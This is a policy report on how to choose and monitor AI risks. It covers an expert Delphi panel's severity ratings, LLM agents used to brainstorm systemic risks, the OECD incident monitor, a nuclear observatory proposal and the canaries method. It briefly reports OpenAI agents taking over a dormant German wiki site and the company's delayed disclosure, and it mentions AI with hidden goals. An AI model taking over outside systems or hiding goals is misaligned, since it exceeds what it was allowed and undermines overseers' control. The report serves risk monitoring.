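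| Competitive dynamics | A race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to build weapons, hack or cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and wealth in few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | AI unintentionally producing or spreading falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

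The order carries little information. Three of the five risks tie at 3.49, and the gap between first and last is 0.05. If the experts on false information had each moved five of their 100 points up by one level, it would have tied for first. The intervals for catastrophic harm also overlap, and all five contain the range from 16.9% to 18.1%. The widest difference, between dangerous capabilities and false information, is probably a real difference in what the experts believed, because those two intervals overlap only at their ends. The rest of the order could easily have been different with another sample of experts.

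The first and third risks also overlap in content. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would arguably belong under both, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

The choice of measure even changes which risks are in the top five. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones had about a 17% probability of catastrophe, and governance failure had about 14%. Neither risk is in the table, although both probabilities are higher than the one for false information. Under pragmatic mitigations, the five risks most likely to end in catastrophe were dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). Competitive dynamics fell to 7%.

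The team also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. No more than 27% of the panel picked any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, followed by power centralization, disinformation campaigns, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

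The rankings are less robust than the finding that three risks are in the top five on all of these measures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization.

### What the percentages mean

Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures, including the 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody has checked whether events to which these experts assign a 20% chance happen about one time in five. The confidence intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that the whole profession is wrong in the same direction.

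The figures may be too high. In long-range forecasting, specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. These are hard to compare with the figures from Saeri's panel, because at least one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, whereas $100 billion in losses was enough for the panel. The researchers say that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but that still allows for a large difference.

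The averages may also combine quite different opinions. An average of 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that a fifth were nearly certain of the outcome and the rest nearly ruled it out. The panel disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI.

It is also unclear how much of the harm would be due to AI. When Peter Slattery, a co-author, announced the results online (Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*), a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how different the probabilities would be for all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. One panellist had a similar problem with a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, whose members then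 miss out on transplants. The panellist wondered whether to count all the resulting deaths or compare them with the most plausible alternative, such as an expensive blood test that many of those patients could not get.

This matters more for monitoring than the exact percentages do. Someone who monitors fraud to decide on AI policy needs to know how much of it AI has added, because total fraud could rise or fall for other reasons.

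The 24 figures should not be combined into an overall probability. The researchers did not ask for one, and they warn against inferring that it is high, because the risks are likely to be correlated. If the risks were independent, 18 of them with a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe would give about an 85% chance of at least one.

The answers are also getting old, since the experts gave them in late 2025, before the models that solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test existed. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise as AI improves, which would show whether the ranking changes.

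### Generating risks with AI agents

The Delphi panel worked from a fixed list, whereas Fröhling and colleagues wanted to find risks that people might not think of, especially systemic ones, which affect institutions or society at large and not only a product's users. People tend to be bad at anticipating systemic risks because the effects are distant and uncertain and result from long chains of causes.

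The researchers used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants start from one development and repeatedly ask what would happen next. One AI use they considered was a "griefbot", an avatar that imitates a dead relative. A chain might begin with families talking to the avatar every day. The company could then raise its prices, because cancelling would feel like a second loss, and mourning would become an unregulated market. In their version, the researchers explicitly asked for a systemic consequence and its impact in the third round.

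Six agents worked through the wheel without seeing each other's answers. All six ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, but each had a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In an earlier trial without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks, so the team added the attitudes to get a better balance. The agents then sorted their consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The team ran the whole process 30 times for each AI use.

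On average, a run produced 86 consequences for the AI toy, including 32 risks (27 without duplicates), and 110 for the griefbot, including 58 risks (47 without duplicates). Runs beyond about the 20th added few new ideas, and the mix of topics hardly varied between runs, so thirty runs of one model are not equivalent to thirty independent panels. The team also tried GPT-5, which produced about 50% more consequences but cost roughly 75 times as much. Current models are far more capable, so these numbers probably understate what agents could do now.

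The researchers recruited online 170 experts in law, design, software, health care and management, and showed them 110 of the risks written by the agents. The experts did not know that the risks came from AI.

| AI use | Technological maturity (1 to 9) | Risks rated | Judged systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that offers companionship | 9 | 25 | 21 |
| Soft toy that answers children's science questions | 7 | 27 | 27 |
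| Griefbot | 5 | 32 | 31 |
| "Death app" that connects people considering assisted dying with providers | 2 | 26 | 24 |

The experts rated the agents' risks on scales from 1 to 5. Average likelihood ranged from 3.57 for the griefbot to 3.84 for the toy, and average severity from 3.51 for the chatbot to 3.70 for the toy and the death app. The experts rated novelty lower, between 2.64 and 2.99, just below the middle of the scale.

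Seven senior specialists, whom the paper calls domain leaders, were stricter. In interviews about the three less mature uses, they judged about three-quarters of the risks to be systemic. For the death app, one leader judged 58% of the risks systemic and another judged 92% of the same list systemic, so the label depends partly on who is judging. The agents' high scores also partly reflect how well they followed instructions, because they were given a definition of a systemic consequence and told to produce one.

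### What people and agents each missed

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople also filled in Futures Wheels. Of these 84 people, 48 worked alone and 36 could ask an AI system for suggestions. Without AI, the experts produced between 7 and 17 distinct risks per use and the laypeople between 14 and 20. Experts with AI produced between 23 and 32, about as many as the agents, but laypeople produced almost the same number with AI as without it.

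A different group of 120 experts rated these human ideas and considered far fewer of them systemic. Among ideas from experts who worked alone, the share was as low as 12% for the griefbot but reached 100% for the death app. With AI help, it ranged from 24% to 63%. The human ideas also scored low on novelty, but the raters thought they were more likely to come true. Because different people rated the two sets, small differences in the scores mean little, but the wide gap in systemic risks is hard to explain that way.

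The participants listed mostly social harms, or legal ones for the death app, and no political or economic risks. The agents suggested that courts might face a flood of lawsuits over avatars of the dead, that companies might profile children for life based on what they told a toy, and that the death app could lead to systematic pressure on vulnerable people. But the agents also listed few political risks, with five for the death app and at most one for each of the other uses. They listed almost no environmental harms, whichever model the team tried.

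After reading the agents' lists, the leaders added 19 risks. One leader raised electronic waste from discarded toys. Another asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse at home and the information never reached a school or the police. For the griefbot, the additions included a company taking over funeral arrangements that families and religious communities used to handle. For the death app, they included a grey market in drugs and pressure on women with little access to health care.

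The leaders also rejected some of the risks the agents listed. Data breaches, for instance, could happen with any AI product. Others were too vague, such as "changes in family values", or affected individuals more than society. One leader asked whether griefbots could really cause a "collapse of social cohesion". Another thought it a stretch to blame griefbot companies for a rise in suicide rates.

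Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should provide breadth and people should provide judgement. Several leaders said that having a list to react to spared them from starting with a blank page. This division of work seems reasonable for the early stage of a scan, but a ready-made list also influences what its readers think about next. A cautious team could ask people for their own ideas first, then show them the agents' list.

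The experts judged how plausible the agents' risks sounded, and nobody has compared those risks with what happened later, so none of these ratings validates them. The companion chatbot would be the easiest use to check because many people already use such products, but a fair test would have to exclude harms that people had already written about when the model was trained.

### Why a severe risk may not be worth monitoring

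Monitoring is useful when some possible result would lead someone to act differently. A severity rating doesn't show whether any result would.

Some risks cannot be observed directly. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery describes competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". No single event marks the start of this risk. A regulator could track how long developers test their models before release, but a shorter period might mean either more haste or better testing tools. Hidden goals in an AI system, as in the Take-Off scenario, are even harder to observe. With many of the broadest risks on the agents' lists, it is hard to tell whether AI caused the harm. A government can roughly measure social cohesion, but a decline would not show that griefbots had caused it.

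The leader's worry about the toy would not come near the top of any severity ranking, but it is much narrower and easier to monitor. A manufacturer could count how often children report abuse to the toy and how many of those reports reach someone who can help, and a regulator could require a way of passing the reports on.

In other cases, somebody is already monitoring the risk. As Stephen Casper observed, company and government evaluations concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks, which cover much of two of the Delphi panel's top five. Another agency that ran the same hacking tests would learn little unless it had reason to doubt the original results. Independent checks have some value, but a team will usually learn more from being the first to monitor a neglected risk than from joining several others on a popular one. Burnham reports that Slattery is working on an index that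 compares recommended practice with what developers, companies and governments do. The index should help to find neglected risks, though a weak response to a risk doesn't necessarily mean that nobody is monitoring it.

The answer may also not affect any available decision. For example, two hypothetical risks might each have a 20% chance of materialising next year. One would cost a country $100 billion, but the country's regulator cannot prevent or reduce the damage. The other would cost $1 billion, and a $300 million safeguard would prevent it completely. Without further information, the regulator should not buy the safeguard, because the expected loss is only $200 million (20% of $1 billion). With a perfect early warning, it would buy the safeguard only in the one year in five when it was needed, at an average cost of $60 million a year. The warning is therefore worth up to $140 million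 a year. A warning about the larger risk is worth nothing to this regulator, even though the damage would be a hundred times greater.

Real warnings are imperfect, so they are worth less than this. The larger risk might also be worth monitoring for somebody else, such as an emergency service that could prepare for the aftermath. Whether the answer would change a decision depends on who is deciding. The Delphi panel also rated users and the general public as most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as most responsible for dealing with them. The people harmed will often be able to do little about it, so whoever monitors the harm needs a way to get the results to someone who can act.

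A risk can be so severe that action should not wait for monitoring. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. By that standard, 18 of the 24 risks already require action under business as usual. Someone who accepts the panel's figures should act on those risks now and use monitoring mainly to find out whether the measures work.

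The panel did not rate how easy the risks are to reduce, which the researchers list as a limitation of the study. The difference between the two scenarios gives some indication. Under pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the probability of catastrophe from power centralization fell by about two-fifths. But the researchers cannot tell whether a larger drop reflects a belief that the risk is easier to reduce or just a higher starting probability, which leaves more room for a decrease.

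It is reasonable to spend some money on severe risks that fail these tests, as long as those responsible say what they expect to be able to observe or decide, and by when. Evidence that a risk is growing might persuade a parliament to give a regulator new powers, and a government that waited for the powers before collecting the evidence might get neither. A risk that nobody can observe today may also be a good subject for research into better measurement.

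### Severity as a first filter

Ranking by severity still makes sense as a first step, because nobody can investigate observability, existing coverage and possible decisions for all 1,725 entries in the AI Risk Repository. Asking experts how bad each of 24 groups of risks would be takes much less work.

Another reason to put severity first is that monitoring can't be worth more than the harm it might help to avoid. In the example above, even a perfect warning about the smaller risk would be worth at most the expected loss of $200 million. If a risk could cost at most $10,000, no further analysis will justify an expensive monitoring programme. So low severity is a good reason to drop a risk, but high severity is only a reason to look at it more closely. Slattery is similarly modest about the results in Burnham's article, describing them as what experts think is "worth paying attention to now".

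The filter should be coarse. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks are at 10% or more, so a cut-off at 10% would remove only a quarter of them. Under pragmatic mitigations, all the figures lie between 5% and 12%, so a small change in the definition of catastrophe could move several risks across any cut-off in that range. A monitoring body could sort the risks into two or three broad bands, then choose from the top band based on what it can observe, what others already cover and what it could decide. OpenAI and the European Union have gone further and written down their criteria for selecting risks.

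Before dropping the bottom band, the body should check why each risk is there. The welfare of AI systems got low ratings, but the scale had no category for harm to an AI system, and Saeri and colleagues warn against taking those ratings to mean the subject is unimportant. The scale also had no category for harm to animals. Slow social changes may also have been rated too low, because people can more easily imagine a cyberattack reaching a given threshold than a gradual loss of skills or friendships.

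Overreliance on AI is a good candidate for such a second look because it ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. It includes emotional dependence on companion chatbots, which a health ministry could measure with a regular survey of young people. If nobody else was running such a survey, and the ministry was considering age limits or advice to schools, the survey could be more useful than another test of whether the newest model can hack.

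## Looking for weak signals in AI incident reports: the OECD's monitor

The Delphi panel and the AI agents worked with risks already identified by people or AI models. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has also tried starting from things that have gone wrong. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, launched in November 2023, searches the world's news every day for reports of harm from AI. The OECD presents it partly as a way to spot future threats early. In the same period, it asked a group of experts about future AI risks and published a list of ten priorities, so the two approaches can be compared.

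### How a news report becomes an incident

The monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". It keeps only the events tagged with an AI-related concept, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 of these a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

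A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem to have nothing to do with harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, based on a summary of each event. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If the summary suggested an incident but two of the three articles describe a hazard, the system relabels the event as a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to fill in details such as the country, the type of harm and who was affected. Finally, the system compares the event with the ten most similar entries in the database and groups those that belong together.

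An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard is one in which it could plausibly do so. Harm here means injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The monitor recorded an incident when attackers used AI tools to take 125,000 documents from Canadian government networks, and a hazard when Greek ministries stopped an AI-driven attack before it did any damage.

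Most hazards are less concrete than the Greek attack. In early December 2026, the 17 newest entries on the OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's public page, were eight incidents and nine hazards. Seven of the hazards were warnings by public bodies or well-known people. Elon Musk warned of human extinction, Denmark's central bank warned of cyberattacks, and a British minister advised people to keep two bank accounts after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Three of the incidents were lawsuits that the courts had yet to decide. Seventeen entries are a small sample, but they suggest that a count of hazards partly measures how often prominent people worry about AI in public, which fits the page's subtitle, "Automated media discourse monitor".

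The OECD's database grew from about 17,629 entries, the newest dated 14 September 2026, to about 19,565, the newest dated 2 December. That is roughly 25 more a day, though the methodology page gives daily rates of both "around 10" and "on average 30". Some of the added entries may not be new events, because the system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. For example, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books dates from 2025, but the monitor lists it under 2 December 2026, apparently because of new coverage of a Croatian author whose work was among those pirated.

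### Where the weak signals are supposed to come from

*Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD's paper on anticipatory governance, distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. Real-time monitoring follows events as they happen. Sentinel monitoring searches news, social media and research for weak signals and disruptions that could have large effects later. The paper counts the OECD's monitor as an example of both. One figure shows weak signals and future threats attributed to the monitor, but the text does not explain how these were selected from thousands of entries. The OECD's published method also has no step for marking an entry as a weak signal.

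A person therefore has to work out what an incident might lead to. One entry from December 2026 concerns parole records that South Korea's Ministry of Justice had published with personal details masked. People could get past the masking with AI tools or by copying and pasting, and the data of 507 people had been exposed for over a year. The incident was fairly small, and AI was not needed to unmask the records. But an analyst looking for weak signals would ask what else relies on the same kind of masking, such as court files or medical records, and whether AI tools make it practical to unmask them in bulk. Perset and colleagues list this step, getting from a present signal to possible futures, among the difficulties of the approach.

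An easy way to start looking for weak signals is to regularly read every entry in the monitor whose type of harm is "Other". This would be a more direct way to find unfamiliar harms than charting the largest categories. Three of the 17 newest entries were labelled "Other". One was a lawsuit by parents from eight US states, who say that Google's Gemini tools in schools erode children's critical thinking. The alleged harm resembles the overreliance on AI that the Delphi panel ranked low for severity.

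The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 broad themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and health, and identifies themes whose share of coverage is rising, intermittent or declining. This can show that a known problem is getting more attention, but a new kind of harm with only four reports would probably go unnoticed within one of these themes.

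Shares of coverage also need careful reading, because they can fall while the number of incidents rises. At a conference in Singapore in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events stayed stable. By December, it reported on its public page that the share had fallen. Suppose 30 of 1,000 AI events a day are incidents or hazards, and a year later 50 of 2,000 are. The share has fallen from 3% to 2.5%, but the number of incidents and hazards has risen by two-thirds. The extra events could be product launches and company results, which have no bearing on how safe AI is. A better denominator would be how much people use AI, which news reports don't measure.

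Changes in the monitor's method also complicate comparisons over several years. The OECD published its definitions in May 2024, six months after launching the monitor, and replaced the original machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024. It is still reclassifying older entries. Until it finishes, a shift in the data around November 2024 could come from the new method rather than from a change in actual incidents.

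### How the experts chose ten risks

The OECD set up its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023. The co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Members came from fields including robotics, education, defence and philosophy, and about a third were women, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). By June 2024, the group had more than 65 members (OECD, 2024).

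OECD staff listed 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions, drawn from research, earlier events and suggestions from the expert group's members. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes how members rated each item from 0 to 10 on two scales. "Importance" meant how important it was for governments to focus on the item, considering the size of its effects and their probability. "Actionability" meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming they had the political will. The Delphi panel had no equivalent of this second scale. Staff also calculated how much members disagreed about each item.

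After revisions, 38 risks remained. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) presents ten of them as the most important priorities, based on research and discussion as well as the survey. Members had asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score meant a problem was hard to act on, not that it was a low priority. Without that distinction, the hardest problems could have dropped off the list.

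Some members also criticised the early results, arguing that people favour what they already know and that AI safety had scored well partly because it is easy to grasp. Later, one participant wanted the group to focus on the future risks with the best evidence instead of artificial general intelligence. That would make the list easier to defend, but it would also favour risks that people already measure, so the group would add less to what incident data can show.

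### The ten risks and the news

The OECD's *AI's potential futures* explains each of the ten. Some of them produce events that journalists can report, and others mostly don't.

| Priority risk | What incident reports can show |
|---|---|
| More sophisticated cyberattacks | Attacks that victims disclose, if someone establishes that AI played a part |
| Manipulation, disinformation and fraud | Individual fakes and scams, but not a gradual loss of trust |
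| Races to develop and deploy AI | Accidents caused by haste, but rarely the haste itself |
| AI objectives that don't match human values | Cases that developers disclose or outsiders discover, often late |
| Concentration of power | Very little until someone abuses the power |
| Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Most large failures |
| Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy | Leaks and court cases, but not surveillance that stays secret |
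| Governments unable to keep up | Harm that a missing rule allowed, after the fact |
| Opaque systems that erode accountability | Disputed decisions, if the people affected know that AI was involved |
| Greater inequality and poverty | Almost nothing, because the change appears in statistics |

Concentration of power is the clearest gap in the monitor's coverage. The OECD is concerned that a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it, and might turn that control into political power. A company that buys a large share of the world's AI chips injures nobody at the time and probably breaks no law. Business reporters would cover the deal, but the monitor's models could reasonably label it unrelated. By the time the company used its position to harm people in a way that met the definition, regulators would have far fewer ways to respond,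 as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. A government worried about this risk would do better to track something like the share of AI computing power held by the five largest owners. In early survey results, the group's members rated harmful concentration of power among the most important items and in the more actionable half, so they thought governments could do something about it.

Rising inequality would be even harder to find in the news. If AI gradually lowered the wages of people in poorer countries, there might never be a single event to report, but a statistical office would see the change in its income surveys.

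The monitor does contain some material on such risks. It recorded a hazard when Chinese companies connected large numbers of Nvidia desktop chips to get around American export controls, and a speech about concentrated power could also qualify. But an entry based on a speech shows that somebody anticipated the risk, not that the risk is growing. Much of the hazard data is other people's foresight, collected from the press without any of the procedures an expert panel uses to question it.

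The main problem with tracking misaligned AI through news reports is delay. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026. OpenAI knew but decided not to disclose it, and the public learned of it from Reuters in early September. In mid-September, OpenAI released six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, with the earliest case dating from October 2025. A news-based system could not have picked up the wiki case before Reuters reported it, however good its classifier.

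### Starting from data or from foresight

The main argument for starting from data is that it doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine, as a panel's list does. The monitor can pick up a problem like the one with the Korean parole records even if nobody predicted it. Incident data can also correct people's sense of which harms are most common. TIME reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often in AI incidents before 2023, but that deepfake videos have since outnumbered all three combined. People had warned about deepfakes for years, but the data showed that they had overtaken harms that had been getting more attention.

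The data, however, contain only what journalists cover. Two of the eight recent incidents involved fake pictures of actors, a pair in South Korea and a woman in Egypt. A similar picture of an ordinary person, passed round by colleagues, would seldom make the international news. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm may not know an algorithm was involved, in which case Event Registry would have no article about AI to tag. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the media makes the information incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. In February 2025 they wrote that the OECD was developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and planned to add court rulings. In December 2026 both were still on the OECD's list of next steps.

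Human editors don't remove the problem. One recent batch in the AI Incident Database (2026), a separate collection whose editors research incidents themselves, included a cluster of cases from Kosovo because an editor had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through the local press. The editor warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The Kosovo cases were real, though, and a search limited to large international outlets might have missed them.

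A record of harm can begin only after harm has occurred, and the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that historical evidence on many emerging AI risks is limited. A government can reasonably wait to learn from the first cases of a scam that costs each victim a few hundred pounds, but not from the first disaster in a power grid.

Perset and colleagues conclude that foresight should complement the monitor, which seems right, but the two need to be connected. A government could take each of the ten risks and ask what it could observe before any harm occurred. Incident reports would provide some of this evidence for cyberattacks, but not for concentration of power. The government could then use the monitor to look for harms that fit none of the ten risks. If these kept appearing, the list would need revising.

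### An observatory that begins with its purpose

Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, propose working in the opposite order to the OECD's monitor. Engineers already use AI to design reactor cores and plan maintenance, and staff and students use chatbots to analyse data and summarise technical reports. Nobody has a good record of these uses. Before discussing how to collect one, Verma and Williams set out three things it should help to protect. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. Security means preventing theft and deliberate releases of radiation. Safeguards prevent the use of nuclear technology for weapons, mainly by accounting for the material.

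They then distinguish three possible motives for anticipating problems in this field: reducing risk, letting more people help shape the future, and questioning the visions of the future that already guide the industry. They want to serve all three, but especially the last two, because they think a vision of nuclear plants without human safety staff is almost certainly driving the current use of AI. They also say that good governance would need public engagement and knowledge of four things: the technology's history, the assumptions of those governing it, its links with other systems, and weak signals.

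They turn to data only after this. They plan an annual international survey of researchers, practitioners, regulators and students, followed by interviews. They also plan workshops that bring together AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public. They would also explore a confidential review board that could publish summaries of trends, since companies may keep some uses secret.

Their reason for not waiting for incidents comes from the history of nuclear accidents. The height of Fukushima's seawall and the position of its emergency generators, both decided before construction began, made the 2011 accident more severe. Decisions about AI could have similarly delayed effects. If an engineer stops reading maintenance reports because a chatbot summarises them, journalists may have no event to cover for decades, but researchers could survey engineers about the habit this year.

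The proposal does not yet show that this works. People who use AI carelessly may be the least willing to describe that use in a survey. A fixed questionnaire can also miss uses its designers never considered, although the interviews would help with that. Starting from a purpose is also easier in the nuclear sector than for AI as a whole, because the sector has about 400 operating reactors, established regulators and long-standing agreement on what must not happen.

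The stated purpose is still too broad for a monitoring aim without a specific decision for the results to inform. The motives could also lead to different surveys. Someone trying to reduce risk would ask which safety checks now rely on AI, while someone questioning the industry's vision would ask who wants plants with fewer people and why. Verma and Williams argue that people should have to declare their use of AI in every aspect of nuclear work. A narrower aim that builds on this could be to find out how often engineers rely on AI summaries in safety reviews, to decide whether a regulator should require a person to check the original documents.

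## Setting monitoring aims before collecting data: the canaries method

Verma and Williams decided what their observatory should protect before they planned any data collection, but they did not specify which decisions its results would inform. Whittlestone and Clark had addressed that problem in their 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI. Under the proposal, a government may pay universities or companies to do some of the measuring, but it sets the objectives itself and keeps the main datasets, search tools and indexes. Analysts who work alongside policy-makers are more likely to find out what the policy-makers need to know. The government also gains staff who understand the technology.

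Their main worry is a "measurement body" with poor links to the rest of government, whose results don't help with any particular decision. Such a body could look successful for years, since it would publish reports and journalists would quote its charts. Whittlestone and Clark therefore recommend starting with small pilot projects, each addressing a policy challenge that some identifiable part of government already faces. They list eight pairs, including these two:

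| Policy challenge | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Understanding how AI may change the jobs people do | Track the use of AI systems for particular economically important tasks |
| Knowing whom to regulate and where to intervene | Monitor the shares of talent, computing power and data that different actors control |

The project on talent, computing power and data would cover the concentration of power, which the OECD's monitor mostly misses.

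The pairs are still too loose to serve as monitoring aims. Half of the eight challenges begin with "understanding" rather than naming a decision. A labour ministry could count the call centres that use AI to answer customers and then not know what to do with the number. It would do better to start from a choice it has to make, such as whether to pay for retraining before call-centre staff lose their jobs or only afterwards. It would then see that it needs figures on hiring as well as software, and needs them before the next budget.

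### How the canaries method works

A ministry may know which decision it faces but not which early signs to look for. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) presents a method for finding them. It is named after the birds that miners took underground because bad air affected them before it affected people. A canary here is an advance in AI that makes many later advances more likely. Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when some distant event will happen, because a date doesn't help anyone decide what to watch in the meantime. Projects that track AI progress did follow many current measures, but without identifying which ones mattered most.

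The organisers first choose an event they want warning of. The method gives no help with this choice, so they need a scan or an expert panel to make it. They then take three steps:

1. Collect milestones. The organisers interview experts from several fields about things the experts know first-hand. Machine-learning researchers may have little idea what human-level AI requires, but they know where their own methods fail. Each limitation becomes a milestone that someone might one day reach. A larger survey can then check which milestones are widely accepted.
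2. Draw the links. The experts arrange the milestones in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can agree on a stricter meaning, for example that B is impossible without A. They either draw separate graphs and merge them or draw one together, voting if they can't agree.
3. Find the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

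Cremer and Whittlestone sketch how this might work for the manipulation of voters. They would interview people who run online influence campaigns, because they know what still limits their campaigns. Suppose the campaigners said that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language technology, language development and evolutionary biology would then map the steps towards a more convincing bot. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest sentiment analysis, software that recognises the feelings expressed in a text, as a possible canary. A regulator could monitor research on it or restrict access to it.

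Bots have since become fluent, but they did so through general-purpose language models that improved at many language tasks at once. A regulator watching only sentiment analysis could have missed how broad the change was.

### A small graph

The paper's more detailed example concerns high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. The example is based on interviews with 25 experts. According to an earlier workshop version (Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*), 14 of them specialised in machine learning or AI, and the others came from fields including philosophy, neuroscience and animal cognition. One question was what deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would never be able to do. The answers produced 34 milestones, including grammar, common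 sense and conscious perception.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves, without the experts, and present it only as an illustration. This is one part of it:

```
Abstract representations
        |
        v
Flexible memory ---> Reinterpreting old data
                ---> Learning from changing data
                ---> Continual learning
                ---> Coping with brittle environments
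                ---> Reasoning by analogy
```

Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it when it is useful and update it. An AI system first needs compact, abstract representations, because it can't store every detail it perceives. Flexible memory then lets it revise old conclusions when new facts arrive, keep learning as its data change, and compare new situations with remembered ones. To do well in "brittle environments", which are complex settings without clear rewards or quick feedback, a system has to remember what it did long ago and work out which of its actions eventually led to good results.

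Flexible memory has five outgoing arrows, so it qualifies as a canary. Abstract representations have only one outgoing arrow in this extract, but they are a bottleneck because everything else depends on them. In the full graph, they also lead to other abilities, including grammar and mathematical reasoning.

Monitoring representations would give the earliest warning, but a less reliable one. If each arrow independently had a 70% chance of being right, the chain from representations through memory to continual learning would have only a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7).

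The choice of canaries also depends on who draws the graph. The workshop version had the same list of milestones but only two canaries. The 2021 paper added a third, the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions.

### What has happened to the milestones

AI has clearly reached some of the 34 milestones. The experts described mathematical reasoning as the ability to develop and search for proofs, and AI did that when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. It is less clear whether AI has achieved continual learning, since the British government's 2026 scenarios still include futures in which AI in 2030 cannot keep learning once it is in use. The graph allows AI to reach one milestone without the other because mathematics and continual learning are on different branches.

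The experts did well to name brittle environments as a weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Developers can train models by trial and error in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This was close to a direct test of another of the 34 milestones, finding the right measure of success for a complex task.

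It is much harder to say whether the canaries gave any warning, because nobody attached a test to them. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic had reported that its model Claude worked alone for more than 30 hours and built a workplace chat app. Such work requires keeping track of what has already been done, but a developer can make this possible by letting the model save notes in files, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as flexible memory. The workshop paper had suggested creating benchmarks for the canaries and asking people on forecasting platforms to predict progress on them, either of which would have required someone to settle the definition.

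The graph also shows only abilities, not what developers put into building them. In the same year, Whittlestone and Clark noted that the computing power used to develop a language model was directly related to its potential benefits and harms, and suggested that governments monitor who was using large amounts of it. Computing power was probably a better early sign than flexible memory for the next few years, since a government could at least estimate it. But it would have missed a more recent change, so even a good early sign may need replacing later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks in 2026 and found that progress there had sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

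None of this is a fair test of the method, because the graph was only an illustration. Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that the way to learn the method's accuracy would be to try it and track its predictions. Three years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed causal mapping as something future researchers could apply to AI risks.

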